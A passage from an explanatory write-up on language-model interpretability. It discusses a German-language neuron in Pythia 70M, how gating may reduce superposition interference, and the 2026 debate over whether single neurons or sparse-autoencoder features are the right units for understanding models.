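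The theory may also not apply to the German result, because it concerns abilities that improve predictions, and connecting the German neuron to the n-grams did not visibly reduce the loss. Quirke and colleagues suggest that changes that rearrange existing mechanisms may follow a different course from changes that add an ability. The result is still evidence against the simpler view that each circuit appears suddenly, together with the ability it supports.

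The early jump also doesn't clearly support the theory, under which separate abilities should have separate transitions. Predictions of general English text, general German text and the trigrams all improved together.

### Does the German neuron reduce interference?

Quirke and colleagues conjecture that the circuit limits interference from superposition. When many n-grams share neurons, unrelated text can partly activate a German n-gram. If the n-gram also requires a signal from the German neuron, these accidental activations do less harm on text in other languages.

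The invented "Damen und" unit from the previous section is gated this way. An ungated version would need only the match and have a constant of −0.5 instead of −1.5. Overlapping features in an English sentence might accidentally give each version an input of 0.7.

| Text | Ungated input | Gated input |
|---|---|---|
| German, real match | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5 |
| English, accidental input | 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.7 − 1.5 = −0.8 |
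| German, real match, neuron ablated | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 |

The gate makes no difference to a real match in German, so the trigram loss would stay flat while the gate formed. Ablation would become increasingly damaging, as Quirke and colleagues observed. The benefit would appear in English and other languages, which the trigram test does not measure.

Later work shows that interference of this kind occurs in trained transformers. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, studied a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" is to "utions" as the next token, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever that connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Interference also occurs across languages. A feature that responds mainly to word endings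 in French and other European languages has its largest output weights on Arabic-script tokens, where they are useless or harmful.

The same study suggests that the benefit of a gate could be small. Within each type of connection, the most helpful weight had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one. A modest reduction in interference might therefore not noticeably change the model's overall loss. Turner and colleagues examined only the final model, so their results don't show whether training builds gates to suppress interference.

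One could test the conjecture by running Pythia 70M on English text with L3N669 fixed at its average German value. Patching could remove the neuron's direct boost to German tokens, leaving only the later layers' response. If the gate suppresses accidental matches, German n-grams should start to activate on English text and the loss should rise, much more at checkpoint 100 than at checkpoint 20. A random change of the same size to the residual stream would show how much of the rise in loss any disturbance would cause.

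That experiment could show that the gate suppresses German continuations, but not that the gate helps the model. To test whether it helps, one could resume training from checkpoint 20 with the neuron's signal blocked from reaching the later layers. If the conjecture is right, this model would continue German trigrams about as well as the original but do slightly worse on other languages. A different neuron might also take over as the gate, so the experimenters would have to check for replacements throughout training.

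## Are single neurons the right unit for understanding a language model?

In the German circuit, a single neuron detects the language, but the later layers seem to represent each n-gram as a pattern across many neurons. For several years, most interpretability researchers treated such patterns as the norm and studied learned features, such as those of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), instead of neurons. In 2026 several groups argued that the field had given up on neurons too early, but Heimersheim doubts that neurons will be enough.

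### Circuits made of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that SAE features did not give smaller circuits than neurons for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. If SAE features are better units than neurons, they should give smaller circuits for the same behaviour. In this task, the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". For each of four sentence types, the researchers ranked the model's components using 300 pairs of sentences that called for different verb forms, then tested the highest-ranked components on 40 new pairs.

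Their score *m* is the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. To test a circuit *C*, they mean-ablated every component outside it and computed its faithfulness:

$$F(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here *M* is the full model, ∅ is the model with all the candidate components ablated, and each *m* is an average over sentences. If the margin were 4 in the full model, 0 with everything ablated and 3.6 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness would be 0.9. They also ablated only the circuit, which should bring the same ratio close to 0.

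Neurons had looked much worse than SAE features in earlier comparisons, partly because those comparisons used the output of the MLP layer as the neuron baseline. That output is the sum of all the neurons' vectors, so its coordinates aren't neurons. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations instead, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They suggest this works because the layer applies its nonlinear function to each activation separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons, whereas nothing similar encourages them to line up with the coordinates of the output.

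The other change was in how they ranked components. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves an activation in small steps from its value on one sentence to its value on the other, and averages the slope of *m* along the way. It is noisy in deep networks, and here it took ten backward passes through the model. Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which needs only one. RelP holds the nonlinear parts of the network at their values for the current sentence, so that everything else is linear, and scores each neuron *v* by

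$$\text{Attr}(v)=\Delta v\cdot\frac{\partial m_{\text{linear}}}{\partial v}$$

where Δ*v* is the difference in the neuron's activation between the two sentences. They used this simplified model only for ranking and tested the circuits in the original. A circuit of around 100 neurons was enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave near-perfect results on both tests, roughly matching the SAE circuits. They counted a neuron again at each token position, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower.

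The connections are much less sparse. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Connections may also be harder to interpret than the components they join. According to *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, even a perfect set of features would have to interact through a residual stream with too few dimensions, so some connections would still be interference.

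Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons important to this question, picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, but changing the "state" group did not alter its top answer. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

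That is compatible with the earlier finding by Gurnee and colleagues that ablating a French neuron in a 6.9-billion-parameter model raised the loss on French by only 0.2%. Loss is an average over every token, and a neuron can determine the answer at a few tokens while hardly affecting the rest.

### How many jobs does a neuron have?

A small circuit doesn't show that its neurons are monosemantic, because the same neurons could take part in many other circuits. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026, Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

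A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, and the term is needed because newer models use gated neurons. Pythia's neurons squash negative inputs to roughly zero, so each has only one direction to interpret. A gated neuron multiplies two numbers, *g* and *u*, both computed from the residual stream:

$$a=\text{SiLU}(g)\cdot u,\qquad \text{SiLU}(g)=\frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}$$

When *g* is very negative, the gate is closed and the activation is close to zero. When *g* is large, the gate is open, and the sign of *u* determines whether the neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream or subtracts it. A researcher therefore has to interpret two opposite effects and four combinations of the signs of *g* and *u*. Cammarata's estimate doesn't mean that 90% of neurons are monosemantic, because a neuron with one function at each pole has two functions.

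The estimate comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says it depends on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single job. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Better tools, newer models and different criteria could all have contributed to the large change.

The essay's argument against superposition relies heavily on InceptionV1, an older image classifier with many apparently polysemantic neurons. When Cammarata retrained it with newer architectural features but the same size and training data, the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires new meanings related to its old ones. For instance, one neuron that detected "iy"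 came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

In the technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested another Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts raised the loss by 2.9%. Given a description of a neuron, a language model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it, but the comparison passages were random, which makes the task easier. The team accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

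The sparsity result may not mean that larger models are easier to understand. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed grew from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also grew with size in the other three families of models that don't use mixture-of-experts. Even if every neuron has a clear function, explaining one prediction could therefore involve hundreds of thousands of them.

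Anthropic's study looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that adds "John" both when a prompt concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if one compares the prompts, but it has the same effect in both. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off or moved their outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

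The direct logit attribution of L3N669 gave similar evidence, since it showed that the neuron's output raises the logits of German tokens as a group. But researchers can't tell from a clear output when the neuron will activate. In the companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though better than keyword or similarity search. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods.

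### Heimersheim's reply to Cammarata

Heimersheim called Cammarata's essay a valuable contribution but was not convinced by its larger claims. He accepts that researchers have probably called some neurons polysemantic because they interpreted them badly. A neuron that seems to respond to both cats and cars may respond to V shapes. He also likes recursive generalization as a possible explanation for why related concepts share a neuron, but doesn't accept it as a general principle of learning. A neuron might first detect meadows and later help to represent dogs, because photographs often show dogs on grass. He also worries that people vastly overestimate how much the field understands.

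He objects mainly to the idea that "neurons is all we need". He thinks language models perform more independent computations, including fact lookups, than they have neurons, which would be impossible if each neuron did only one thing. He expects them to use computation in superposition, in which groups of neurons compute more functions than there are neurons. This differs from only storing features in superposition.

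In *StefanHex's Shortform*, where he posts short notes, Heimersheim gives the example of GPT-2, which has learned many facts about Michael Jordan and Michael Phelps but can't represent them all at the token "Michael". To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it has to combine "Michael", "Jordan" and "sport" to get "basketball". Each fact is a logical AND, and a model that memorises many facts needs more ANDs than it has neurons. With 100 features there are 4,950 possible pairs, more than twice the 2,048 neurons in one layer of Pythia 70M, although a model would need only some of those pairs.

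Contextual n-grams have the same structure, since the model should continue the sequence only if both the right tokens and the German signal are present. They don't correspond to single neurons, as we would expect if Heimersheim's view is right. But 189 hand-selected trigrams are far too few to show that the model has run out of neurons, and the model could spread the trigrams across neurons for other reasons.

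In the Anthropic study, Shone and Dunlap agree that facts are distributed, since a researcher usually has to change many neurons to make a model get one wrong. But those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a model could store many facts by combining a smaller number of reusable concepts, and each neuron would remain readable. The dispute therefore depends more on whether this alternative account covers most facts than on whether facts are distributed.

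Heimersheim also distrusts explanations based on the examples that activate a neuron most strongly, such as the essay's explanation of its "Christmas neuron". These explanations can be plausible but incomplete, because they leave out what the neuron does when it activates at ordinary strength. He did not make a firm judgement, because Cammarata argues that weak activations matter less and because he was waiting for the technical paper.

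That paper supports Cammarata's point only on average. A 2.9% rise in overall loss could hide large effects on particular kinds of text. If German made up 1% of a dataset and normally had the same loss as the rest, a 10% rise on German alone would raise the overall loss by only 0.1%. Measuring the damage separately for each language or task would be a better test. This criticism applies less to the case for L3N669, because Quirke and colleagues classified thousands of the neuron's activations and ablated it on ordinary German text, instead of relying on the examples that activated it most strongly.

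Heimersheim also found some of the evidence against superposition weak, because it came from layers retrained with as few as ten neurons. Superposition works well only with large numbers of neurons, so he would not have expected it there.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, reached the opposite conclusion about large layers. Linsefors expects this kind of compression in the residual stream, where the need for space is greater, but not in the neurons. Compression in both places would cause too much interference, and the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit.

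One commenter who replied to Heimersheim questioned whether monosemantic and polysemantic neurons are really different. "Cat faces" already covers kittens, lions and drawings of Garfield, and someone who naturally grouped cat faces with car fronts would call a neuron that responds to both monosemantic. On this view, we learn about human categories, and nothing about the network, when we reinterpret the neuron as a detector of V shapes. This is a good objection to measuring what percentage of neurons are monosemantic, but a weaker one to causal tests. Tigges and colleagues try to avoid the problem by classifying a neuron by its role in circuits and treating the similarity of the texts that activate it as secondary.

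### Do very small models teach us anything?

In an earlier note, Heimersheim doubted that researchers would learn much from TinyStories models, some of which write sensible text with only eight layers and 64 dimensions. He worried that these models might just implement bigrams and trigrams, so that "boring statistics & heuristics" would explain everything they do.

Pythia 70M is larger and learned from much more varied text, but the worry applies to the German result in one respect. Quirke and colleagues explained how the model completes trigrams, which it could still do after a string of random German words. We therefore can't learn from the study how a model reasons or follows the meaning of a sentence. Still, a plain trigram table would give the same prediction wherever the three tokens appeared, while the German circuit's prediction also depends on the wider text. The circuit shows how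 a model can combine that context with a memorised sequence. Larger models need to do this too, though they may do it differently.

### Sparse autoencoders as the alternative

An SAE gives researchers more units than there are neurons, but it reconstructs the activations imperfectly. Arora and colleagues point out that the errors are hard to interpret. A single concept can also split across several features.

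Heindrich moved from neurons to SAEs after the German study. A grant-funded plan to study circuits made of SAE features became *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, a test of whether single features generalise. Heindrich and colleagues used several datasets to look for features that indicate whether a question can be answered. Within a dataset, the best SAE features were about 80% accurate, and linear probes were about 90% accurate. The features transferred unevenly to new datasets.

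A feature that seems to represent "this question is answerable" in one dataset may depend partly on that dataset's style, and the same could be true of a neuron. The German probe used parliamentary text in both languages, so it provides little evidence about what L3N669 does in conversation or fiction. The lower accuracy of single features matters less for circuit analysis, because a probe can achieve high accuracy with information that the model never uses.

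Heimersheim has questioned another common argument for SAEs, which is that they reconstruct activations well. He compared them with K-means clustering, which replaces each activation with the centre of its nearest cluster. At first, only SAEs with more than 100 features active at once seemed to match clustering. Josh Engels and Adam Karvonen then pointed out errors, mainly that he had compared two different definitions of unexplained variance:

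$$U_A=\frac{\sum_n\|x_n-\hat{x}_n\|^2}{\sum_n\|x_n-\mu\|^2},\qquad U_B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_n\frac{\|x_n-\hat{x}_n\|^2}{\|x_n-\mu\|^2}$$

Here *x̂*<sub>n</sub> is the reconstruction of the activation *x*<sub>n</sub>, and *μ* is the average activation. Suppose two activations have squared distances of 1 and 9 from the average, and squared errors of 0.5 and 0.9. Then *U*<sub>A</sub> is 1.4/10 = 0.14, and *U*<sub>B</sub> is (0.5 + 0.1)/2 = 0.30. The same reconstruction therefore explains 86% of the variance by the definition based on *U*<sub>A</sub> and 70% by the one based on *U*<sub>B</sub>.

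When variance explained was defined the same way for both methods, clustering explained 72–87% of the variance in Pythia 70M's activations, about as much as basic SAEs but less than better ones. Heimersheim does not take the corrected result as evidence for or against SAEs. It does show that good reconstruction is weak evidence that activations consist of sparse features, since clustering does fairly well without that assumption.

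He would rather identify features by how the model responds to changes in its activations, because this depends less on the choice of dataset. A researcher he mentors found that models respond somewhat differently to changes along SAE and steering directions than to changes along random directions. The response fitted an exponent of about 2.3, where 2 would mean that no direction is special to the model. This is some evidence that SAE directions matter to the model, but pathological directions can also have high exponents. The researchers found some when they searched for directions that maximised the exponent.

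### Removing German by decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition divides up a model's weights instead of its activations. It tries to write the weights as a sum of components, each able to carry out one mechanism on its own. A 2026 LessWrong post used VPD, one such method, to remove German from a language model while preserving English and other languages. Heimersheim was impressed that the other languages survived, but asked whether an SAE would have done as well, since an SAE also learns from large amounts of German text. He expected VPD to do better, and said the size of the gap would help him judge how impressive the result was.

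Linsefors uses VPD as evidence against superposition, because it found fewer active MLP components than there are MLP neurons. An example that Heimersheim gave for two earlier methods, APD and SPD, is a reason for caution. Suppose that a network represents three features in two dimensions, as directions *v*<sub>1</sub>, *v*<sub>2</sub> and *v*<sub>3</sub> spaced evenly around a circle, and multiplies each by 5. The weight matrix is 5*I*, where *I* is the identity matrix. The natural components are one matrix per feature, but their sum is too large:

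$$5v_1v_1^\top+5v_2v_2^\top+5v_3v_3^\top=7.5\,I$$

A method whose components must add up to the actual weights can't find these three. If VPD has the same requirement, it could report too few components exactly where superposition occurs.

The comparison Heimersheim asked for should also include neurons. Ablating L3N669 raised the loss on German by over 10%, but this is far from removing the model's ability to predict German. A fair test would ablate selected neurons, SAE features and VPD components in the same model, and measure how much each ablation can raise the loss on German for a given rise on other languages.
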